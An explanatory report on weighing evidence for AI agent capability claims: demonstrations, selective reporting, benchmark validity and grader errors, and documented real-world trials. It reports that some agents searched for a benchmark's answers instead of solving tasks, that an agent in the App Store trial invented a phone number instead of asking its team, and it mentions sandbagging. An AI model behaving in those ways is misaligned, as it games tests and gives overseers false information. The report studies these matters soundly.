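# Evidence of capability in AI agents: demonstrations, engagement and self-reports compared with held-out tests and replication

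## Capability claims and what counts as evidence for them

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) combined with software that lets it take many actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents write and test code, operate websites, deal with customers and search for information. Buyers want to know what an agent can do before they rely on it, and researchers and officials want to know because they worry about misuse or accidents. All of them draw on launch videos, popular social media posts, things the agent has made, the developer's own figures, test scores and trials by outsiders. A capability claim is a statement that an agent can do a particular thing, and both "agent" and "can" are ambiguous in such a statement.

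### Model, scaffold, tools and budget

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around it that let it act, remember and use other software. A tool may be a web browser, a command line or a function that searches a table of flights. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the agent stops or uses up its budget, which is the number of steps or amount of text, time or money that its operators allow. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to finish. Testers add a harness, which is software that connects the agent to a set of test tasks and records the result. They also keep a log of what the agent read, wrote and did.

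Usage varies. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" for both kinds of software, and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its scaffold together.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) varied the model and the scaffold separately. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring), using more than one scaffold on several of them, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models under a common scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, so readers could seldom tell whether a result was due to the model or the scaffold. Higher reasoning effort, a setting that has a model work through more intermediate steps, lowered accuracy in most runs. On a test of scientific data analysis, the small model o4-mini scored 27%, while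 GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. They also found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name.

An agent's capability is a property of a model used with a particular scaffold, tools and budget, on a particular kind of task, at a particular date. A claim that names only the model leaves most of these conditions unspecified.

### Four claims about booking a flight

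Suppose a developer announces that its agent can book flights. The announcement could mean at least four things.

A capability claim can be an existence claim, such as that an agent has booked a flight at least once under stated conditions. One case is enough to support it, provided the case is genuine. Anthropic's guide uses the same example to distinguish the record of a run from its outcome. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

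A rate claim goes further and states how often the agent succeeds at a kind of task, such as 80% of ordinary requests for a return ticket. Checking it requires the number of attempts, a description of the requests and a rule for success. A loose rule can count failures as successes. In their leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card for a flight booking, and a grader (the test, program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded) that looked only for a reservation would pass them. Even an accurate 80% could describe either an agent that always succeeds at the same four fifths of the requests or one that succeeds at every request four times in five, and only repeated runs can show which.

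The developer may also mean that the agent did the work unaided. This is an autonomy claim, and it comes in degrees. It hardly matters if a person typed in a password. It matters more if the person noticed that the agent had picked the wrong date and restarted it, because that person did the part of the work that a traveller would most want to hand over. For this reason, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, ask evaluators to specify what human intervention they allow and how much.

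Last, the announcement may be a comparison claim, such as that one agent books flights better than another. Such claims are easy to get wrong, though they look modest. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined the published results of TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. The leaderboard covered nine models under two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that require reading or changing the database, the general scaffold trailed by 13 points. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general scaffold often closed conversations without triggering that ending. The grader had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's runs but only 51% of the general one's, and the harness had recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When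 Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two scaffolds tied in the results pooled over the nine models.

Most of that gain comes from tasks that only require a lookup. It is weak evidence of capability because the rule passes any run on those tasks that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the rise is smaller, from 0.28 to 0.33, but all 23 newly passing runs contain the change. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error on their own archive, so there is little doubt that it exists. It is less clear how the two scaffolds compare model by model, because each cell is based on only one or two runs of the benchmark and the scaffolds had different step limits.

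None of these claims implies the next. An agent can succeed almost every time with a person's help, or succeed once on its own by luck. The better of two agents may still book most flights incorrectly.

### Four questions to put to the evidence

Evidence can fail to support a capability claim in several ways, and four questions help identify them. This report uses them as a working order for the material that follows, but they are not an established standard in the field.

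The event may not have happened as shown. The film of the booking may omit an hour of waiting, or the reservation may not exist. The agent may also have had help, for example from someone off camera who chose the fare. Even when an agent reaches a right answer by itself, it can do so by a route that has little to do with the skill in question. In the logs of the leaderboard study, some agents searched the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task. Finally, the agent may not succeed on other tasks of the same kind. Booking a single fare from London to Rome on a well-known airline's site doesn't show what the agent would do with three passengers, a stopover and a misspelt name.

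Good answers about the event and the agent's part in it can be enough to support an existence claim. A rate claim also requires a good answer to the last question, and a comparison requires the same answers for both systems.

### How strongly an observation counts

Evidence comes in degrees, and probability theory supplies a measure. Take a claim H, a rival H′ and an observation E. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H′ is true. In the simplest case H′ is just the denial of H. A ratio above one favours H, a ratio below one favours the rival, and at exactly one the observation is no evidence between them. Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other, and the rule for revising them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets it out, is

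posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The same entry gives a courtroom example. A defendant's blood matches a trace at the scene, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If the defendant had a 1% probability of having left the trace before the match was considered, the odds move from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A juror who mistakes the 5% for the probability that someone else left the trace would conclude that the defendant left it with 95% probability.

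Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flight-booking agent succeeds on either 80% or 10% of ordinary requests, and an observer puts the odds of the higher figure at 1:4. She picks a request at random and the agent books it correctly. A success is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely if the higher figure is right, so her odds become 2:1. A success on a second, independently chosen request would multiply them by 8 again, to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. A failure on the second request would instead multiply them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, lowering them to roughly 0.44:1, or 31%.

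The strength of this evidence depends on how the observation came about. If the developer picked the filmed booking out of many attempts, a weak agent would probably have produced a success too, so the likelihood ratio for the claim about the agent's success rate falls towards one. The same film may still be good evidence that the agent booked a flight once. The agent's closing message that the flight is booked has a likelihood ratio near one if agents write that message whether or not the booking went through.

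Likelihood ratios also depend on assumptions about the instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls these auxiliary hypotheses, such as how a measuring device produces its readings. On the airline leaderboard, the auxiliary hypothesis was that a stored zero meant a grader had checked the run and found a failure, but about half of the general scaffold's runs had never been checked. Outside worked examples, people can rarely put exact numbers into the formula, but rough bounds often suffice. Most of the benefit comes from routinely asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

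### From a score to an ability

People report test scores as measures of "planning" or "reasoning", which a tester cannot check directly, as they could check a reservation in a database. Psychologists faced this problem long ago. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that a theory proposes people have and that their test performance supposedly reflects. The question of construct validity arises whenever investigators have no outside criterion or range of tasks that they accept as fully defining the quality they want to measure.

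Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test X whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. If somebody claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, however, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator then looks for results that would be much more likely under one interpretation than the other. X correlates at .68 with an existing anxiety scale and at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with vocational aim or social class, which makes ambition a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws connecting a construct to other constructs and to observable things its nomological network, and they thought that investigators could at best adopt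 a construct, never prove it correct.

One of their checks concerns coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, it has little validity. The check applies almost unchanged to an agent whose developer has tuned it to a benchmark.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define the construct validity of a language model benchmark as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claim drawn from the result. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The problems also require reading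 comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure in either. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but ask for greater clarity when its results are interpreted as evidence of "logical reasoning".

In a review of 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, 29 experts found that some 78% of the articles define what they measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested. Only 53.4% offer any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures are approximate, since agreement was moderate (.524, where 1 is perfect) when second reviewers read a sample of 46 articles. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

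Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which directly tested whether benchmark labels correspond to distinct abilities. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The study excluded tasks with more than one turn, so the result applies to agents only by extension. The models also varied hugely in size, and if larger models do better at almost everything, nearly any two benchmarks will rank them similarly, even if they measure different abilities. Still, readers have little reason to assume that a "reasoning" score measures something a "knowledge" score would miss.

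### Why a failed attempt does not show inability

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if pupils often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score is no longer clear evidence of weak mathematics. Agents can fail for many more reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. Researchers call the effort to bring out what a system can do elicitation. When elicitation is inadequate, a failure shows only that this attempt did not work.

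Agents sometimes fail because of how a test is set up. One benchmark in the leaderboard study instructs agents not to guess, and some agents, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers they had found. Anthropic's guide describes tasks whose tests assume a file location that the instructions never mention. Anthropic advises that when the strongest models score zero over many runs, the task is most often broken. A grader can also be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

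Budget also limits what benchmarks can measure. In their essay on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one agent-built compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, at about $20,000. Spending that much on each of several hundred benchmark tasks is infeasible, so a benchmark may miss what an agent could do with a larger budget. Kapoor and colleagues also treat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, as incidental to the ability under test. In the flight example, if a CAPTCHA stops every run, the strong and weak agents both always fail, so the likelihood ratio is one and the observer learns nothing about which agent she has. If it stops half the runs at random, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, compared with 0.22 without the CAPTCHA.

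However, whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the claim. A CAPTCHA that stops an agent from booking a flight is incidental to the claim that agents can compare fares and fill in forms, but not to the claim that they can buy a traveller a ticket from a site that uses CAPTCHAs.

Models may also perform below their ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, written by the AI safety group Redwood Research for evaluators who need an upper limit on what a model might do, lists three reasons: deliberate underperformance to appear safer (sandbagging), a learned aversion to harmful tasks, and imitation of how a human would respond when another method would work better. The paper treats the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question.

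If a developer can blame the set-up for every failure, no result will count against its agent. A developer who blames the set-up should name the obstacle, remove it and check again, as Liu did with the missing grades. A failure is good evidence against a capability claim when a known solution passes the grader and the log shows that the agent reached the site with working tools and budget to spare but still booked the wrong flight.

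## Demonstrations

An agent's success, like its failure, can be due to the set-up. A demonstration is a success that someone with an interest in it has chosen and presented. That interest is often financial, as when a company launches a product, but it can also be a researcher's hope for attention, and neither implies dishonesty. In a test, the tester fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the rule for success beforehand, and reports the result whatever it is. Someone preparing a demonstration can choose all three after seeing the agent succeed. A viewer usually can't tell from a recording alone whether it shows a test or a demonstration.

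### From a film to a capability

A two-minute film of an agent booking a flight is not enough to show that the agent can book flights. The airline's site may have been a mock-up, a person may have picked the fare, the agent may have repeated steps that engineers had scripted for that one site, or the developer may have filmed forty attempts and kept only one.

Evidence that answers one of these objections seldom answers the others. She can confirm the booking from the airline's records, but she needs a log to find out who chose the fare, a changed task to expose a script, and a count of attempts to judge how lucky the filmed one was. Small doubts also add up, so if she is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given the steps before it, she should be about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

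### Selection among attempts

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds in one attempt, and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, a developer who runs it 40 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of getting at least one success to show. Fourteen attempts are enough to make a success more likely than not.

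An observer might start with a 20% probability that an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and an 80% probability that it succeeds only 5% of the time. If the developer announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of the stronger agent is 0.9/0.05, or 18, which raises the observer's 20% to 82%. If the developer makes 40 attempts and shows the best, the stronger agent is practically certain to produce a success, but the weaker one also produces one with probability 0.87. The ratio is then only about 1.15, which raises the 20% to 22%.

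Viewers rarely know k, the number of attempts. A viewer who thinks one attempt and forty are equally likely should use a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so a reasonable suspicion of selection removes most of the film's value as evidence. If the developer had also reported the 39 failures, the full record would have overwhelmingly favored the weaker agent.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If an agent makes the same mistake each time, more attempts don't raise its chance of success. Developers can also select across tasks. A developer who makes one attempt at each of 40 different tasks, with a 5% chance at each, has the same 87% chance of at least one success, and can then name the agent's capability after whichever task worked.

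Whether a customer can reproduce the success also depends on who has to pick it out. If a program can do so, as a proof checker can, the customer can buy a system that makes up to 40 attempts, checks them, and succeeds 87% of the time. The customer must also provide an expert if only an expert can recognise a success.

### Google's operating system

In May 2026 Google (2026) announced that a team of agents had built a working operating system from scratch, and stressed that they had done so "from a single prompt". The announcement promoted Antigravity 2.0, an application for running such teams, and a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents had written the kernel (the core program that controls the hardware), the file system and the drivers for screen and keyboard. The system could run FreeDoom, a free counterpart of the 1993 video game Doom. The work took 93 subagents (agents that another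 agent starts for part of a job), 15,314 calls to the model and over 2.6 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter use. At list prices it would cost $916.92.

Further down the same post, Google says the prompts it used to direct the team run to "many thousands of lines". They define seven kinds of agent. A Sentinel takes the user's request and starts an Orchestrator, which divides up the work but writes no code. Explorers plan, Workers write the code, Reviewers and Critics look for faults, and an Auditor checks for faked results. The Sentinel also kills and restarts agents that get stuck.

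In a Princeton-led critique published the same week, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called the single-prompt claim misleading. They took the thousands of lines to be the prompt itself. Google's wording could also mean that a team of agents received one short request on top of thousands of lines of standing instructions. Either way, people wrote a great deal of text for the agents before the run began, and Google did not report how much of it they had tuned to building an operating system.

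Google also did not report the number of attempts. It says the first build to work from end to end finished "suspiciously quickly" because the agents had consulted conversations from past runs that the team had forgotten to clear. The team added safeguards and started again. There were therefore earlier runs, including at least one whose success didn't count, and the $916.92 appears to cover only the last run. Google says the final run had no human guidance or corrections. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, it does not define that standard or say whether anyone restarted the run or approved a step by hand.

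Google itself raised the possibility that the agents had copied the operating system's code. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and many versions are public, so the agents may have reproduced code from memory or from the internet. Google responded with a second demonstration, in which the agents built a small version of AlphaZero, a published system that learns board games by playing against itself. This doesn't show where the operating system's code came from. Comparing it with public code or searching the logs would have helped, but Rabanser and colleagues found no sign that Google had done either. Outsiders couldn't run these checks because Google didn't release the prompt, code or logs. Google did offer the same agent team to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, so they can test whether it will build an operating system for them, but that test wouldn't show how the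 team built Google's.

Google acknowledged that the system had no floating-point arithmetic, hardware acceleration or sandboxing (isolating programs from one another for safety), and that its code fell short of what experienced developers would write.

Rabanser and colleagues credited Google with publishing the cost and the token count, which many similar announcements had left out. They also concluded that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods, with little or no help, without getting stuck or confused. A reader objected in the comments that an account nobody could check can't support that conclusion. The objection is fair for the Google case on its own, particularly as Google had built a way to restart stuck agents. Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion is safer as a judgement about such projects as a whole, some of which left outsiders with something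 to examine.

### Three products that outsiders could examine

Kapoor and colleagues survey three of these projects in their essay on open-world evaluations. In January 2026 Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a code editor, had hundreds of agents based on GPT-5.2 build a web browser. The agents worked uninterrupted for a week and wrote over a million lines of code, including their own engine for drawing web pages. The browser could display simple websites, but users complained of basic faults, such as a welcome page that hung when they built the program with the standard script. Lin's project supports the claim that a large group of agents can keep making progress on a single program for a week, but not that they can produce a browser people would want to use.

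Anthropic's $20,000 C compiler, which Nicholas Carlini had Claude write, followed in February. It compiled the Linux kernel and passed a large fraction of the standard test suites. Outside users then reported that, as delivered, it would not compile "hello world", a beginner's program of a few lines. A compiler can handle an enormous program under conditions its maker prepared and still fail on a trivial one on someone else's machine, so the failure does not refute the Linux result, but it does show that the compiler was not ready for general use.

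Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disputes over both projects to the announcements, neither of which made clear what the experiment was measuring. They found the results very impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for long stretches on a well-defined task, but less so as evidence that agents can deliver usable software. Large totals can hide this difference, since lines of code and hours of running time measure the work that went in. When Derrick Choi of OpenAI had an agent build a design tool in February 2026, he reported 25 hours of running time and 35,000 lines of code but, according to Kapoor and colleagues, gave no substantive analysis of what the finished tool could do.

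In the third project, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, on top of another tool called Vite. The announcement claimed coverage of 94% of Next.js for $1,100 in model fees. Later analyses found persistent security weaknesses, which the coverage figure does not measure. They also pointed out that the agent relied heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had already built for Next.js and Vite. An agent with a good set of tests can check its own work after every change, but most new software has no such tests. The project shows that an agent can cheaply reproduce much of an existing, well-tested product, but the $1,100 is not an estimate of what it would cost to create a comparable framework where none existed.

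These complaints are partly to the projects' credit, because users could make them only about software they could try. Nobody outside Google could run its operating system, so no such complaints exist about it.

### Successes with the attempts counted

Selective reporting is easier to see in mathematics. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao objected that in much of the evidence on AI and mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements a numerator without a denominator, and they set out to supply the missing total of attempts.

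Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public catalogue of them. Bloom chose a set he judged especially interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026, and this set became 68 conjectures. Each agent had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

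Lean removes most doubt about whether a success is genuine, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in its report on ten results that OpenAI had announced that August. Bloom checked this for the 18 benchmark statements that a program had translated into Lean. The other 50 came from an existing public library.

The results appeared in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation that ran the test. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts Astra solved five:

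| Problem | Result | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

A company that wanted a demonstration could pick one result from this table and truthfully announce that an AI had settled an open Erdős problem for $47, or refuted a 1931 Erdős conjecture for $405. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each problem solved.

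The table also shows where the simple selection formula fails. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 listed attempts, about 7%, but its chance of success varied by problem. It solved two problems every time, three some of the time and the other 56 never. Among the problems it solved, extra attempts made a difference only for the three it solved some of the time. The record is too short to show that Astra can't solve any of the other 56. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row with probability 0.30, so it may be able to solve a few of them.

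The count of two depends on the $300 limit for each attempt. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs using a cheaper model's prices and let attempts run to about $550. Astra disproved problem 1 during that run, but the disproof cost $405 at the true prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score and listed it with the additional attempts.

The 3% is also specific to a hard set of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and resolved nine, also about 3%. But volunteers had translated those statements without selecting for importance, and some were variants or parts of a larger problem, so the two results are quite different achievements.

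### Hidden human labour

Even a full count of attempts does not show what an agent can do if the agent did not make them. In 2018 Albert Saniger founded Nate, an app that was supposed to let users buy from any shop's website with a single tap. After the user chose an item, such as a pair of shoes, artificial intelligence would select the size, enter the address and pay. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he raised more than $40 million, partly by telling investors that the app worked without human intervention except in certain "edge cases". Prosecutors allege that the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed them by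 hand.

In a parallel civil case, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), alleges that Saniger told one investor that the automation rate was above 90%. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025), in *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing*, describe a further allegation that he had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. When they wrote in July 2025, no court had ruled on these allegations, both cases were dormant and Saniger lived in Spain. The law presumes him innocent. The exact figure is also uncertain. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites press reports from 2022 that people handled between 60% and 100% of purchases during 2021.

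If the allegations are true, the demonstrations would have passed most of the checks a careful investor might think of. She could pick the shoes herself so that the seller couldn't choose an easy task, repeat the purchase ten times and count every attempt, and wait for real shoes to arrive. She still couldn't tell whether a machine or a person had filled in the form, because the contractors would have succeeded too. Each purchase therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one as evidence of who did the work.

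She would have needed to see how the orders were processed. Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. Without that data, she could have tested the automation by sending orders faster than people could handle them.

Partial automation would have made her task even harder. According to the indictment, Nate's engineers built bots in late 2021 to complete some of the purchases. Leiva and colleagues report that the SEC alleges these bots were far simpler than the technology Saniger had described and failed when a website changed slightly. A machine would have completed those purchases, but it would still have lacked the ability investors thought they were paying for.

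### What one success can refute

One genuine success refutes the claim that no agent can do a task, however many failures came before it. An agent whose success rate is exactly zero will never succeed, whether it makes 40 attempts or 4,000, so selective reporting cannot account for a success. Hidden human labour or a copied answer could, so both have to be ruled out. The task must also be the one that agents supposedly cannot do. Google's system, if authentic, refutes the claim that agents cannot write an operating system that runs a simple game, but not the claim that they cannot write one to replace the system on an office computer.

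Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent's best result deserves study in its own right. An average over hundreds of tasks is the right measure for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent now. Governments and companies also need warning of what agents may soon do widely, and for that purpose it is reasonable to give an agent a large budget, help it past incidental obstacles and look for its best result. Such a trial needs documentation, but the approach is sound. For some kinds of misuse, the best of many attempts is also the right measure, because an attacker needs only one success. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 independent attempts.

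A low score under a fixed budget can understate what AI can do. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI keeps outside solutions separate from models' scores because they did not follow its protocol. Astra's score is still 3%, but anyone who took that figure in September as the limit of what AI could do with these problems would have been wrong within two months.

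## Documented single trials in the real world

A trial that looks for an agent's best result needs documentation, because the people running it make many choices that readers can't see. Kapoor and colleagues call such trials open-world evaluations and define them by five loose criteria. The trial takes place in a real setting with live users, services or platforms. Each task would take a person days or weeks. The trial has only one task, or a handful, so that the evaluators can study each closely. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading the logs closely instead of by an average score.

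No single criterion decides whether a test counts as an open-world evaluation. Anthropic's C compiler project ran in a sandbox rather than a live setting, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task that involved humans and was judged qualitatively. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the results by hand and an ordinary benchmark when a language model grades them.

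A company could meet all five criteria and still publish only the run that went well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore count agents' work as an evaluation only if someone has systematically and publicly documented what the agent did. The essay version also requires documentation of the human experts' role and the end result. In an open-world evaluation, unlike a demonstration, the evaluators also commit to the terms beforehand and would publish a failure. In practice the difference is one of degree. Their survey includes the compiler and Cursor's browser, and almost every trial in it lacked a stated target, a record of human help, public logs or a joint account of cost and capability.

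### An app for the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues founded CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such trials regularly. In the first, CRUX #1, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Other tests had already covered coding, so the evaluators were more interested in the publishing requirements: security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public address, compliance questionnaires and a review by Apple. The trial would succeed if the app appeared in the store. The evaluators also counted how often a person had to help.

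The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a browser and keep working for days. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. Two dry runs exposed faults in the scaffold, but they ended before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The evaluators told the agent that they were testing it and would count avoidable requests for help. They reasoned that a capable model might guess it was being tested anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knows about the test.

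In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which about $25 was for development and submission. Almost all the rest paid for checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. During the wait, the agent began, without prompting, delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

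People stepped in five times. Two interventions were necessary because Apple stops software from clicking through sensitive dialogs, such as those for approving a two-factor login. A third was a restart after OpenClaw crashed, and a fourth was the human approval that Apple requires before release. Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth as avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find the developer account's credentials, which it already had, and a team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found an access key where it expected one and resumed checking on the review.

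The agent also made an error that the evaluators noticed only when they reviewed the logs later. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the team. Apple approved the app anyway. The evaluators suspect that telling the agent about the test encouraged it to avoid asking. If so, counting interventions is a flawed measure of independence, because an agent can lower the count by guessing when it should ask. The count of one avoidable intervention therefore makes this agent look more independent than it was.

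How to count the OpenClaw crash is also debatable. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as an infrastructure fault and say this was a judgement call. That is reasonable if the claim is about what Claude Opus 4.6 can do. But for someone who wants to know how well the model works in OpenClaw, the scaffold is part of the agent, so the crash counts against the agent.

The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store page had a badly formatted screenshot. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection. Still, the app is in the store and the logs are public, which is good evidence that an agent can take a simple app to publication with very little help. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before announcing the result, because spammers might use agents to submit thousands of apps. A single success largely justifies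 that warning, since a spammer doesn't need every submission to succeed.

### One success in one attempt

A developer who wants to rely on the agent needs to know how often it succeeds, and CRUX #1 provides almost no evidence of that. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes any success rate at which either a result at least as high as the observed one or a result at least as low would have a probability below 2.5%. In a single attempt, the probability of success is the success rate itself, so one success excludes only rates below 2.5% and leaves an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

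For n successes in n independent attempts, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.025^(1/n). Six successes in a row bring it above 50%, and 36 bring it above 90%. At about $1,000 each, 36 runs would cost about $36,000. Checking on Apple's review less often would make the runs much cheaper, but Apple's reviewers would still have to review 36 test apps.

The same arithmetic explains why Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot rank agents. If a second agent had tried the task once and failed, its interval would run from 0% to 97.5%, nearly all of which overlaps with the first agent's. Results can easily vary more between two runs of one agent than between two agents.

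A success in a single attempt announced in advance is strong evidence against a very low success rate, even though the interval is wide. CRUX #1 comes close to that case, as long as the team would also have published a failure.

### The case against relying on benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues argue that trials like this are necessary because benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do.

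Their argument that benchmarks overstate capability starts from how people build them. A benchmark task needs a precise specification and an automatic grader. Developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a program rewards its successes. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, also supports this kind of training. Even if developers never train on the test tasks, they may train on very similar ones. Scores can then rise without a matching improvement in real work, which involves vague instructions and unexpected events that benchmarks mostly leave out.

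These premises are plausible, but they show only that training can inflate a score, not by how much. Real-world tasks may not stay protected from this for long. Publication in the App Store is also a precise criterion, so a developer could train agents to meet it, though slowly if each review decision takes ten days. Real-world graders can also be lenient. Apple approved an app with a switch that didn't work and a fictional phone number, much as weak tests pass faulty code.

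Benchmarks arguably understate what AI agents can do, because they count being blocked by a CAPTCHA as a failure, report the average result instead of the best one, and can't be run with large budgets.

Measuring a success rate is too expensive for some tasks but not others. In FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI gave every problem a substantial budget and could still report a success rate, because a computer can check a proof. When only an expert can judge the product, grading stays expensive even if running the agent becomes cheap, so a small number of closely studied trials may be the only practical choice.

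None of this shows that a single trial measures an agent's ability more accurately than a benchmark does, and Kapoor and colleagues present the two as complementary. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that an agent may show an ability in the lab but be limited in a specific use. Success in a single trial may not carry over to other uses either. For example, success with a breathing app that Apple approved without objection is weak evidence that an agent would succeed with a banking app that Apple rejects twice.

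### What the evaluators should report

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state in advance which ability they are testing and what a success would imply. Otherwise readers will disagree about what an impressive product shows, as they did over the compiler and the browser. CRUX #1 tested the submission process, so the app's broken sound switch hardly affects the main finding.

Evaluators should also record when, why and how people stepped in, so that readers can see who did the work and, if they disagree about the OpenClaw crash, count it differently. Kapoor and colleagues concede that even a careful record may not show how much credit the agent deserves, since a one-sentence hint may contain the idea that solves the problem. Usually, though, human help makes a success weaker evidence that an agent can work alone, while failing despite help is stronger evidence that it can't.

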